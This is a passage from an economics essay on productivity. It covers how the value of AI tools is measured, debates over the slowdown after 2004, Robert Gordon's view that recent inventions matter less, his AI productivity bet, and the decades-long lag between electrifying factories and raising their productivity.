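An earlier estimate for 2024 was $97 billion, based on the same $98 multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months. That was about fourteen times what AI companies earned from these tools in the US that year. The latest total is a little over half a percent of GDP. It rose by $56 billion in eight months, or nearly 0.2% of GDP, so including it in GDP would make recent growth look slightly faster.

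The average and the median differ because people value these tools so unevenly. In figures that Collis presented for the $98 estimate, 44% of users would give up the tools for a month for $1, while 12% would refuse even $400. That 12% accounts for about half of the average (0.12 × $400 = $48), so the total depends heavily on a small group. If some of them were counting what AI does for them at work, part of the value may already be in GDP through their employers' output.

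### Whether mismeasurement explains the slowdown after 2004

American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones and social media spread during the second period, so several economists suggested that growth had continued but statisticians were missing more of it. A constant error would not explain the slowdown. If statisticians missed half a point a year in both periods, true growth fell from 3.3% to 1.8%, the same 1.5-point drop as in the official figures.

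Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that without the slowdown, American GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. For measurement errors to explain the whole gap, the average American would need to have been getting $8,400 a year in unrecorded benefits that did not exist in 2004.

Syverson compared the missing output with estimates of what the internet is worth to consumers. Most of these start from what people pay for broadband, since people need a connection to use the free services. Updated to 2015, they range from $17 billion to $132 billion. A much larger estimate also counts the value of the time people spend online. For this one, Syverson valued every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage and added it to income, for a total of $128,400 per person. The study behind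 this approach had estimated the benefit of the internet at up to 3% of such a total, or about $3,850. After allowing for the share of people with broadband and subtracting the benefit that already existed in 2004, he arrived at $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output.

Syverson also compared 30 countries and found that productivity growth had slowed in 29 of them, by an average of 1.2 percentage points a year. If unmeasured digital benefits were the cause, the measured slowdown should have been larger in countries where people used or produced more digital technology. But its size was unrelated to the share of households with broadband, and he found no reliable link to the size of the digital industries.

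The missing output is also hard to attribute to the industries that would have produced it. If it all came from American makers of computers, software, media and telecommunications, their real output would have had to reach nearly five times its 2004 level by 2015. Official figures show it reaching 1.6 times that level.

Finally, Syverson looked for signs that companies were paying workers to make products they then gave away. This would push measured national income above measured GDP, because the wages would be counted but the output would not. Measured income did exceed measured GDP after 2004, but the gap first opened in 1998, while productivity was growing fast, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

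Byrne and colleagues corrected the official figures to see whether the productivity slowdown would shrink, but it got slightly bigger.

| Percentage points per year | 1978–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published growth in output per hour, business sector | 1.50 | 3.26 | 1.44 |
| Added by correcting prices of computers and communications equipment | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Added by also correcting software and specialized equipment | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
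| Added by also counting more intangible investment, such as training | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The error in computer prices grew after 2004, but it distorted measured output less. Official figures understated the annual fall in those prices by 8 percentage points in 1995–2004 and by 12 points afterwards. However, GDP includes only what a country produces, and by then the US was importing most of its computers. Computer and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of American business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014.

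The slowdown also appeared in industries where output is relatively easy to measure, including manufacturing, utilities, and wholesale and retail trade. A shift towards services that are hard to measure did not cause it. When Byrne and colleagues recalculated TFP growth with each industry's share of the economy fixed at its 1987 level, the slowdown was almost the same.

### Replies to the tests

Both studies concentrate on digital technology, but growth may be missing from the statistics elsewhere too. For this reason, Aghion and colleagues looked at the whole nonfarm business sector. Their main estimate of missing growth rises from 0.48 percentage points a year in 1996–2005 to 0.65 in 2006–13, an increase equal to about a tenth of the fall in measured growth. When they measure market share by payroll instead of employment, missing growth rises from 0.31 to 0.73, which would explain about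 a quarter of the fall. When they count new workplaces from opening day, missing growth falls between the two periods. Mismeasurement outside the digital industries may therefore have contributed to the measured slowdown, but it cannot have been the main cause in any of these estimates.

Syverson's comparison between countries has two limitations. He accepts that similar measurement problems could have arisen in many countries at once. He also measured household use of digital technology by broadband access in 2007, which may be a poor measure of how much people in each country gained from smartphones over the next seven years.

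The corrections to equipment prices are uncertain too. By 2014, software and specialized equipment made up 68% of American investment in information technology, and nobody has good price data for either. Byrne and colleagues tested the effect by assuming that, after 2004, software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than reported, and that earlier figures were correct. This added only about 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

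Others object that free services bring real benefits, even if these don't belong in market output. Byrne and colleagues agree, and suggest that market productivity may have become a worse guide to well-being. But they calculate that the growing value of free online services between 2002 and 2011 was equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of business growth a year, while measured growth fell by 1.8 points.

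On the most generous estimates, unrecorded internet benefits would explain just under a third of the slowdown after 2004, and creative destruction about a quarter. Even if the two don't overlap, over 40% of the slowdown remains unexplained. Less generous estimates would leave more, so most of the slowdown was probably real.

### Changes to official statistics for AI

In March 2025, the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rules for compiling GDP. Under the new edition, countries should show AI separately within investment in software and count data as an asset that organizations produce. Once countries adopt the rules, economists will see more clearly how much businesses invest in AI, but GDP will still leave out what people gain from using free chatbots.

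## The argument that recent inventions matter less than earlier ones

If most of the slowdown after 2004 was real, recent inventions may have done less for output than earlier ones. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, is the best-known advocate of this view. He set it out in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), in the 2012 paper on whether American growth is over, and at length in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*.

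Gordon divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first, from 1750 to 1830, produced steam engines, cotton spinning and the early railways. The second, from 1870 to 1900, produced electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water. The third began with computers around 1960 and peaked with the web in the late 1990s. Output per head in Britain had grown by only about 0.2% a year in the four centuries before the first revolution, so Gordon sees no reason to assume that fast growth will last forever.

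He thinks the inventions of 1870–1900 mattered most, and sorts them into five groups.

| Group | Early steps | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Light bulb (1879), first power station (1882) | Factory motors, washing machines, refrigerators, air conditioning |
| Internal combustion engine | Four-stroke engine (1877), Benz's car (1885) | Lorries, aircraft, suburbs, supermarkets, motorways |
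| Running water and indoor plumbing | Ten times as many city waterworks in 1900 as in 1870 | Sewers, far less disease from dirty water |
| Oil and chemicals | Synthetic dye (1856) | Plastics, new medicines |
| Communication and entertainment | Telephone (1876), phonograph (1877), radio (1899) | Sound films, television |

In 1882, only 2% of houses in New York City had a water connection. Most housewives there, like those in North Carolina, had to carry water in and carry it out once it was dirty. Keeping a horse for a year cost about as much as buying one, which Gordon compares to spending $30,000 a year to run a $30,000 car. By 1926, 93% of Iowa farmers owned a car. Life expectancy rose from 45 years in 1870 to 79 by the time Gordon was writing, and it improved three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second.

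### Gains that could happen only once

Gordon explains the slowdown after 1972 by arguing that many of these gains could happen only once. Until 1830, nobody could travel faster than a horse or a sailing ship. By 1958, passengers on a Boeing 707 flew at 550 miles an hour, and airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. Homes that had been freezing in winter and stifling in summer reached a steady 22°C all year. The US went from 75% rural to 80% urban. Gordon argues that Americans had made most of these gains by 1970 and that the remaining ones were refinements, such as regional jets, suburban ring roads, and central air conditioning in place of window units.

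The gains from any invention eventually run out. Libraries, for example, could replace their card catalogues with computers only once. Growth slows only if newer inventions also offer less than the old ones did or arrive less often.

Gordon argues that many recent inventions offer less than earlier ones because they improve on something people already had. The video recorder combined film and television, and the mobile phone extended the telephone. The telegraph, by contrast, cut the time needed to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes. Gordon also recalls a critic who watched television for a week for The New Yorker and was surprised by how closely life in 1950s sitcoms resembled his own. He doubts that a visitor to the 1890s would have the same reaction.

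Gordon also thinks computers ran into diminishing returns unusually quickly. Their power grows exponentially, but the people using them have the same number of hours in a day. Once a word processor can keep up with a typist, a faster chip does little to increase the typist's output. In 2000 he concluded that the greatest benefits of computers were probably a decade or more in the past. Productivity growth stayed fast for another four years and then slowed, which he regards as confirming his scepticism.

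### What the plumbing question shows

Gordon asks people to choose between plumbing and everything invented since 2002. If they keep the plumbing, they also keep older electronics, including a Windows 98 laptop with access to Amazon. Anyone who chooses the newer inventions has to walk to an outhouse, even at 3am in the rain.

People usually prefer plumbing to a decade of portable electronics, which is good evidence that plumbing is worth more to them. This preference is much weaker evidence about growth, which depends on what an economy adds in a given period. Most people would give up plumbing before food, but farming is thousands of years old and accounts for little of today's growth. The comparison is also uneven because it compares ten years of inventions with a technology that took about forty years to spread through American cities.

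Moreover, the question mostly reveals consumer surplus, which GDP leaves out, along with the housewives' unpaid work. Plumbing therefore shows how much life improved but explains little of the rise in measured productivity. Gordon has to explain that rise with inventions such as the electric motor and the lorry, which directly raised what paid workers could produce.

Growth can also slow even if new inventions are as valuable as earlier ones. Gordon points out that a larger economy needs more innovation each year to grow at the same percentage rate. An invention that adds $100 billion a year to output raises a $10 trillion economy by 1%, but a $20 trillion economy by only 0.5%.

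### How much of the lost growth computers restored

Gordon compares the computer boom with what came before by asking what American output per hour would have been in 2012 if earlier trends had continued.

| | Output per hour in 2012, in 2005 dollars | Compared with the 1972–96 trend |
|---|---|---|
| If the 1948–72 trend had continued | $83.30 | 69% higher |
| Actual | $53.70 | 9% higher |
| If the 1972–96 trend had continued | $49.40 | – |

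The late-1990s revival left productivity 9% above the slow trend, but productivity would have had to be 69% above that trend to return to the fast one. Computers and the internet therefore made up for about 13% of the loss (9 ÷ 69).

The result depends on using 1948–72 as the standard, when growth was unusually fast even for the period that Gordon credits to the great inventions. If productivity had grown after 1972 at the 2.33% average of 1891–1972, it would have ended up about 46% above the slow trend, and the revival would have restored about a fifth of the loss. The calculation also leaves out any contribution computers made to growth before 1996, although Gordon thinks growth in 1972–96 would have been even slower without them. The true contribution of computers is therefore larger than 13%, but the revival still fell far short of restoring the old trend.

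### Slow growth while the great inventions were spreading

Income per head grew slowly between 1906 and 1928, even though electricity, cars, paved roads and plumbing were transforming American cities. Gordon points this out himself, and it is the most awkward fact for his account. In his figures, real GDP per head rose from $6,332 in 1906 to $8,090 in 1929, or 1.1% a year, and then grew by 2.4% a year until 1957. His single average for 1891–1972 hides this acceleration.

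Gordon calls the slow growth a puzzle and suggests, plausibly, that measurement problems may be responsible. Official GDP figures go back only to 1929. For earlier years he uses estimates he made with the economist Nathan Balke, so growth speeds up almost exactly where the data change. Price indices of the time may also have missed much of the benefit of new goods, as later indices did with lighting.

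But this explanation weakens the rest of Gordon's case. If statisticians could miss most of the benefits of electricity and cars, slow measured growth after 2004 is weaker evidence about the value of smartphones. Economists have tested whether mismeasurement explains the recent slowdown and found that it accounts for only part. Gordon's paper contains no similar test for 1906–28.

Measuring growth by output per head may explain part of the puzzle. In 2000, Gordon dated the golden age of TFP growth from about 1913, so efficiency was already improving quickly for most of this period. TFP can rise quickly while output per head grows slowly if people work fewer hours or firms add less capital.

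Delay is another possible explanation. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and the gains arrived mainly in the 1920s. Delay fits the timing better than measurement error, because it would produce both a slow start and a later boom. Measurement error explains the boom only if statisticians began to miss less after 1928. However, Gordon rejected delay as an explanation for computers. He has to hold that electricity raised productivity slowly and computers quickly, and the productivity figures available in 2000 were not enough to show whether that was true.

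New inventions could also have caused the boom. Gordon attributes part of the rapid growth of 1928–50 to technological advances made during the 1930s, citing the economic historian Alexander Field's book *A Great Leap Forward* (2011). He attributes another part to military spending, which was a large share of GDP in 1950. If the 1930s produced important advances, mid-century growth was only partly a delayed effect of the inventions of 1870–1900.

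Gordon could reply that those advances built on the earlier inventions. He counts television, air conditioning and the interstate highways as follow-ups. But in 2000 he also remarked that computers and the internet were subsidiary inventions, since they needed electricity. By that rule, the boom of 1996–2004 would be credited to the great inventions too. The amount of growth he attributes to them therefore depends heavily on which later inventions he counts as follow-ups.

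### Whether new ideas still raise growth

In a passage that Gordon quotes, his colleague Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, judges a technological era by whether its inventions lead to further ones or merely fill gaps. By that standard, he thinks the computer age and 1860–1900 each have as good a claim to be an industrial revolution as Britain's original one. Gordon reserves the term for a large acceleration in output and productivity across the whole economy. The two views are compatible, since an invention can make many others possible long before those add much to output or productivity.

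The economist John Cochrane makes a more direct case for optimism. He suspects that the printing press was the defining invention behind modern growth, because it let people build on discoveries made far away. The internet has again made sharing ideas much easier, so he hopes that growth in income per head can return to 2.5% a year. If he is right, the internet would affect output mainly through later inventions, and Gordon's comparison of gadgets would leave out that effect.

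The decade after the web boom gave little support to this hope. Gordon, in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, observes that the United States issued patents at a faster rate in 2006–16 than in earlier decades, while productivity growth declined. He attributes part of the decline to researchers becoming less productive. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) treat this as a separate explanation from the claim that recent inventions are minor. Good ideas may still be available but take more and more work to find. Growth slows under both explanations, but if research effort is the constraint, anything that greatly reduces the effort needed could speed growth up again.

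Slow growth in the 2010s may also have had less to do with technology than Gordon's argument implies. Business productivity grew by only 1.1% a year between 2010 and 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022) describes research that attributes this to "excess layoffs" during the Great Recession. If firms cut too many jobs, output per hour jumps at first and then grows slowly while they hire people back. Slow productivity growth in the 2010s would then be weak evidence about the value of smartphones.

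### The headwinds and the 1.4% forecast

Gordon's forecast for the US depends on both inventions and six "headwinds" that he expects to hold back living standards. To show how much the headwinds could slow growth, he subtracts them one by one from the 1.8% annual growth in real GDP per head between 1987 and 2007.

| Headwind | Subtracted, percentage points | Growth left |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring baby boomers | 0.2 | 1.6% |
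| Education levels no longer rising | 0.2 | 1.4% |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| Competition from cheaper foreign labour | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| Energy and environmental taxes | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Repaying household and government debt | 0.3 | 0.2% |

The 1.4% in the second row is Gordon's forecast for growth in GDP per head between 2007 and 2027. The remaining rows are about consumption growth for the bottom 99% of earners. He admits he chose the final 0.2% for shock value, because it matches British growth between 1300 and 1700.

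Cochrane objects that most of the headwinds would lower the level of income without permanently reducing its growth rate. A bad policy that makes a country 20% poorer sets it back about a decade if growth then continues at 2% a year. Halving the growth rate would do far more damage over a century. ITIF's *Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014) criticizes Gordon's follow-up paper for really being about taxes, government transfers and inequality. Gordon partly concedes the point, since he says the later subtractions need not reduce GDP growth.

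The forecast has been roughly right so far, and if anything slightly too high. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, real GDP per head grew about 23% from 2007 to 2024, or 1.2% a year. At 1.4% a year, it would have grown about 27%. To average 1.4% over the full twenty years, it would have to grow about 2.3% a year from 2024 to 2027. Productivity has grown faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s, but an ageing population works fewer hours per head, so the final average will probably fall a little short.

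The success of Gordon's forecast only weakly supports his view of inventions. He made the forecast before the financial crisis, and by early 2012 GDP per head was already 8% below the path he had predicted. By 2024 the gap was only about 3%, so growth after 2012 was faster than the 1.4% he had forecast, partly because unemployed people were returning to work. Gordon also assumed that innovation would continue to add as much to growth as it did in 1987–2007. He considered this generous, but it means he reached 1.4% by subtracting only for demography and education.

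### Gordon's view of AI

In 2018, before chatbots became widespread, Gordon called the effect of robots and AI evolutionary rather than revolutionary, because they were replacing workers slowly and only in a minority of industries. He still held this view in March 2025, when he told Marketplace, "It's not going to be a revolution" (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025). He expects AI to raise productivity, but not the way electricity or computers did, because he doubts that it can automate a large enough share of tasks. He also points to the modest growth of the previous twenty years, when smartphones and apps were spreading.

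Gordon's older argument about diminishing returns applies less well to AI than to earlier computers because it relied on a person having to use the machine. When software does the work itself, its user's time limits output much less. The blog post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes an economist who produced 10,000 lines of usable code in one day with AI, far more than he could have typed. Gordon's other objection to computers, that many jobs need manual skill or personal contact, still applies to chatbots and coding tools.

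Gordon has a $400 bet with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson that productivity in American private nonfarm businesses will grow by an average of no more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon thought faster growth unlikely because the average had been only 1.1% in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson expected AI to spread through almost every industry and speed up research, though only after firms had spent years reorganising.

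Brynjolfsson is currently ahead. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026) reports calculations by the Harvard economist Jason Furman showing that productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. Gordon would win only if growth averaged less than about 1.3% a year for the rest of the decade. The 14 forecasters who answered the question in Metaculus' *Long Bets series* gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance.

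If Brynjolfsson wins, Gordon will have been too pessimistic about productivity in the 2020s, but not necessarily wrong about AI. Furman estimates that AI accounts for perhaps half a percentage point of the roughly 14% rise in output per hour since 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far, and they attribute the recent pickup mainly to factors that predate generative AI.

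## Electricity: why factories took forty years to gain

The electric motor is the standard example of a long delay between an invention and its effect on output. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used electricity to run machinery in 1883. Over the next three decades electric light spread through city homes, but productivity in American manufacturing grew slowly, and it began to grow quickly only after the First World War.

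In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. History News Network, summarizing his paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, notes that anyone looking in 1900 would have seen few signs that electricity was making businesses more efficient. David argued that motors raised productivity only once owners had redesigned their factories around them.

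### From one engine to a motor for every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how factories powered their machines before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down from those to the machines. Belts also carried power between floors through holes in the ceilings, and these holes helped fires spread.

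Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when the work called for a different order. All the shafts turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

The first owners to electrify put a motor where the engine had been. In 1895 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, visited a textile mill in Connecticut where one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. Some factories kept this arrangement long afterward, including a shoe factory in Maine that used it until 1962.

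In the 1890s engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement known as group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 departments. Managers could shut down an idle department or run a single one at night, and a broken shaft stopped only the machines in its group. Managers also had more choice about the shape of the building. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory whose six wings, at right angles to the main block, would have been very awkward to reach with belts.

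Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by 1% at most.

The last step was unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, because it often needed five to seven times as much total motor capacity as shared motors did. The machines in a group rarely all worked at full power at once, so a shared motor could be sized for their average load, while an individual motor had to handle its machine's peak. Devine thinks unit drive became the most common arrangement only during the late 1910s and 1920s.

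### What unit drive made possible

Once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved directly from one to the next. They could also build single-storey factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that these were cheaper because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. Workers had better light and cleaner air without the belts, which had kept greasy dust moving around the room.

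Production also became steadier. Belts slipped under heavy loads, and a machine with two or three pulleys had only a few speeds, so workers often ran it more slowly than the job required. With unit drive, they could control the speed more closely. A failed motor stopped only one machine, and managers could rearrange or extend a department while the rest of the factory kept working.

In 1901 Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts. These reports came from enthusiastic early users at engineering meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller. But some benefits were easy to verify. The US Government Printing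 Office, for example, fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building.

### Why owners waited

Many owners had good reason to keep an old factory that still worked. Suppose it can make a product for $90 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electrified factory could make the same product for $75, but its owner would also have to recover $20 on each one to pay for the building and machines. Replacing the old factory would raise the cost from $90 to $95. A company with no factory has to pay for a building and machines either way. If a new factory of the old type also costs $20 per product, its total is $110, so the company should choose electricity. Electric utilities did find it easier to sell power to firms that were building new plants than to firms with their own generators.

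Power was also expensive or unavailable in many places. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. By 1919, 57% ran on electricity from utilities. Alternating current had made it practical to send power over long distances, and steam turbines had made large power stations much cheaper to run than small ones. David and Wright add that states took over regulation from towns, which let utilities build regional networks and raise the money for them. The real price of electricity fell substantially from about 1914–17, and the share of factory power that came from electric motors rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

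Cheap power was of limited use without suitable machines. Toolmakers had designed their products for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range to unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to vary. That limitation mattered less as factories bought more specialized machines that did the same job every day.

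Engineers also had to work out which arrangement suited which factory. They were debating group drive and unit drive by 1895, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses. Buying motors did not guarantee a gain in productivity, so some utilities offered advice along with electricity. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

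### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures show how late the gains came. The first column of numbers is the electric share of power capacity driving factory machinery. The other two are indices of manufacturing productivity, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
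| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electricity's share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points in the following decade, but output per hour rose by only 12% in the first decade and by 72% in the second. Because owners installed motors at much the same pace in both decades, the pace of installation cannot explain why productivity took off in the second. The spread of unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, can explain at least part of the difference.

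David and Wright report that TFP growth in manufacturing also sped up, from less than 1% a year for about three decades to more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth rose in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade.

David and Wright take this breadth as a sign of a common cause. They borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises evenly, like dough with yeast, and growth that pops up in unrelated places, like mushrooms. Harberger had found the mushroom pattern in the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s, while David and Wright find the yeast pattern in the 1920s.

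Changes in capital use are more specific evidence of electricity's role. Unit drive did away with shafts and heavy buildings and kept materials moving, so factories should have needed less capital per unit of output. Capital per unit of output rose in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but fell in 15 of them in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital tended to grow more in industries that had electrified more of their power.

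Factories were also adopting other new methods. Henry Ford had openly shared the details of his moving assembly line, and other manufacturers copied it during the 1920s. Chemical plants were switching from batch to continuous production. David and Wright treat these changes as part of electrification, because they worked better with power delivered by wires than by shafts, or because they relied on electrical controls and cheap power. Counting them as separate inventions would give electricity less of the credit for the productivity gains.

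### The jump in wages

David and Wright argue that technology alone cannot explain the surge. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this flow, and in the early 1920s Congress passed laws ending mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier.

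Expensive labour makes old factories obsolete sooner. In the example above, suppose higher wages add $15 to the cost of each product in the old factory but only $8 in the electrified one, which uses less labour per product. Keeping the old factory now costs $105 per product and replacing it costs $103, so the owner has a reason to rebuild.

Employers also became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Reliable workers were worth more in an electrified plant, where a mistake at one machine could hold up the whole flow of materials. Industries with larger gains in output per hour also tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital. If employers had merely been replacing workers with machines, larger gains in one should have meant smaller gains in the other. David and Wright conclude that the new layouts and the new employment practices reinforced each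 other.

Britain offers a partial test of the electricity explanation, because real wages jumped there too but its factories electrified later. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year in 1873–1913 to 1.9% in 1924–37, and capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and manufacturing TFP grew faster in 1929–37 than in 1924–29, as we would expect if electrification raised productivity. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones.

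Yet Britain never matched the American surge, despite having cheap power and higher wages. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience with expensive labour. American employers could also recruit a growing number of high-school graduates, who could read instructions and adapt to new routines, while Britain let its apprenticeships decline without replacing them. These explanations are plausible, but British exporters were also losing their traditional markets in the 1920s, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of schools or managers.

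### How much of the surge came from electricity

*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) recalculates American TFP growth between 1899 and 1941 for 38 industries. It confirms that the 1920s were exceptional for manufacturing, which made up about a quarter of the economy but accounted for about three quarters of its TFP growth in that decade. However, it rejects the idea that electricity drove this growth through spillovers, which are gains in other industries that the producers of electricity and motors were not paid for. The main example of such a gain is the redesign of factories.

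To look for spillovers, they tested whether TFP growth had sped up most in the industries that added the most electric motor power per hour of work. They warn that economists have no agreed way of measuring spillovers. Even with spillovers included, they estimate that Gordon's great inventions together could have accounted for 55% of TFP growth in the 1930s. They give most of the credit to an American economy in which new firms and methods could easily displace old ones.

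Both sides agree that productivity grew quickly in a wide range of industries. This cannot settle the argument, because strong competition or a general rise in wages would produce the same pattern as a technology that every factory uses. Both studies also compare whole industries, so they cannot show whether a factory that installed unit drive gained more than a similar one that kept its shafts.

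The war also makes the surge look more abrupt than it was. TFP fell in 13 of the 38 industries between 1909 and 1919, and some of the later growth was probably recovery. Growth then sped up by an average of 4.8 percentage points in the six industries where it had slowed most in that decade. The figure of 13 groups out of 14 is also measured against that wartime decade.

Averaging over longer periods removes most of this distortion. In Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour grew by about 1.4% a year from 1889 to 1909 and by 3.3% from 1909 to 1929, so growth more than doubled even if 1919 was an unusually bad year. David and Wright leave out the war and find a similar result, with growth of 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 and 5.1% in 1919–29.

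The late gains in factories only partly explain Gordon's puzzle of slow growth before 1928. The manufacturing surge began around 1919, but in his figures income per head did not speed up until almost a decade later. Bakker and colleagues find that TFP in the private economy grew faster in 1929–41 than in the 1920s, even though manufacturing TFP grew more slowly. From 1899 to 1941, trade, railways and farming contributed more to TFP growth than any single manufacturing industry. Factory electrification can therefore explain much of the growth in the 1920s but not all of the mid-century boom.

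### Steam took even longer

The steam engine is further evidence that important technologies are slow to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, finds that steam added very little to British productivity growth before 1830. Steam engines did not supply as much power as water until that year, when they still made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital. Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years, compared with about 40 for electricity. The version Crafts published in 2004 dates steam's greatest impact to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

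Crafts estimates part of steam's contribution from the fall in its cost. At 1900 prices, a year's supply of one horsepower cost £7.90 in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. The saving of £3.90, multiplied by the 9.66 million horsepower in use, comes to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Over forty years, this adds only 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Investment in engines and railways added more, but steam's total contribution never reached the 0.68 points a year that Crafts reports for computing and communications equipment in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

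Steam was delayed mostly by the time needed to improve the engine, whereas much of electricity's delay came from having to rebuild factories. Early steam engines burned too much coal to compete with water power in most places. The high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century used about 60% less coal than Watt's for the same power. Devine notes that factory owners who switched from water to steam did not have to change how they distributed power or arranged their machines.

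### What would have misled a forecaster in 1900 or 1915

In 1900, a forecaster would have found no effect of electricity in the productivity figures. That was almost no evidence about what motors could eventually do, because they supplied less than 5% of factory power. The obvious way to calculate the benefit from engineering data, estimating how much coal motors saved, would also have been misleading. It gives a gain of at most 1% of production costs, because it treats the motor as a better steam engine and leaves out everything factory owners could do once they had removed the shafts that drove their machines.

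A forecaster who believed the reports of 20 or 30% more output would have been closer on the size of the gain but could easily have expected it too soon. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, calls this mistake "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age. People see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead, and when the gains don't arrive on time, others dismiss the technology.

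The speed of adoption also determines how visible the gain will be. If unit drive raised output by 25% in every factory, and factories made up a quarter of the economy, total output would rise by about 6%. Spread over thirty years, that increase would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Spread over ten years, it would add about 0.6 points.

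By 1915 the case against expecting large gains from electricity would have looked much stronger. Factories had been using electric motors for over thirty years, and motors probably supplied about two fifths of their power. Yet output per hour had grown by only 1.5% a year since 1899, and output per unit of capital had been falling for decades. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that factories had used electricity long enough to judge it, and that it was a modest improvement.

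The electric share of factory power was a poor measure of how far factories had changed, because it counted a motor that turned a long shaft in the same way as motors attached to individual machines. The number of new factories using unit drive would have been a better guide, but Devine notes that nobody collected comprehensive figures on this. A forecaster would instead have had to read engineering journals, ask toolmakers how many of their machines came with motors, and watch the price of electricity from utilities.

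None of this would have revealed that mass immigration was about to end for good. In 1915 people could reasonably expect immigration to resume after the war and keep wages down. It also wouldn't have shown how long the boom would last. Manufacturing TFP growth fell back to about 2% a year in 1929–37. David and Wright warn against predicting one technology's timetable from another's. Adding steam's 80-year delay to 1882, when Edison's first power station opened, would have put the electrical boom in 1962.

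## Computers: the missing gains, the late surge and the second slowdown

Solow (1987) wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark comes from *We'd Better Watch Out*, his review of *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. They believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage of it, but said they did not need to show any break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He thought they were embarrassed, like everyone else, because what people felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth in every country, including Japan. Economists had been discussing Solow's remark for three years when Paul David compared computers with the dynamo in 1990.

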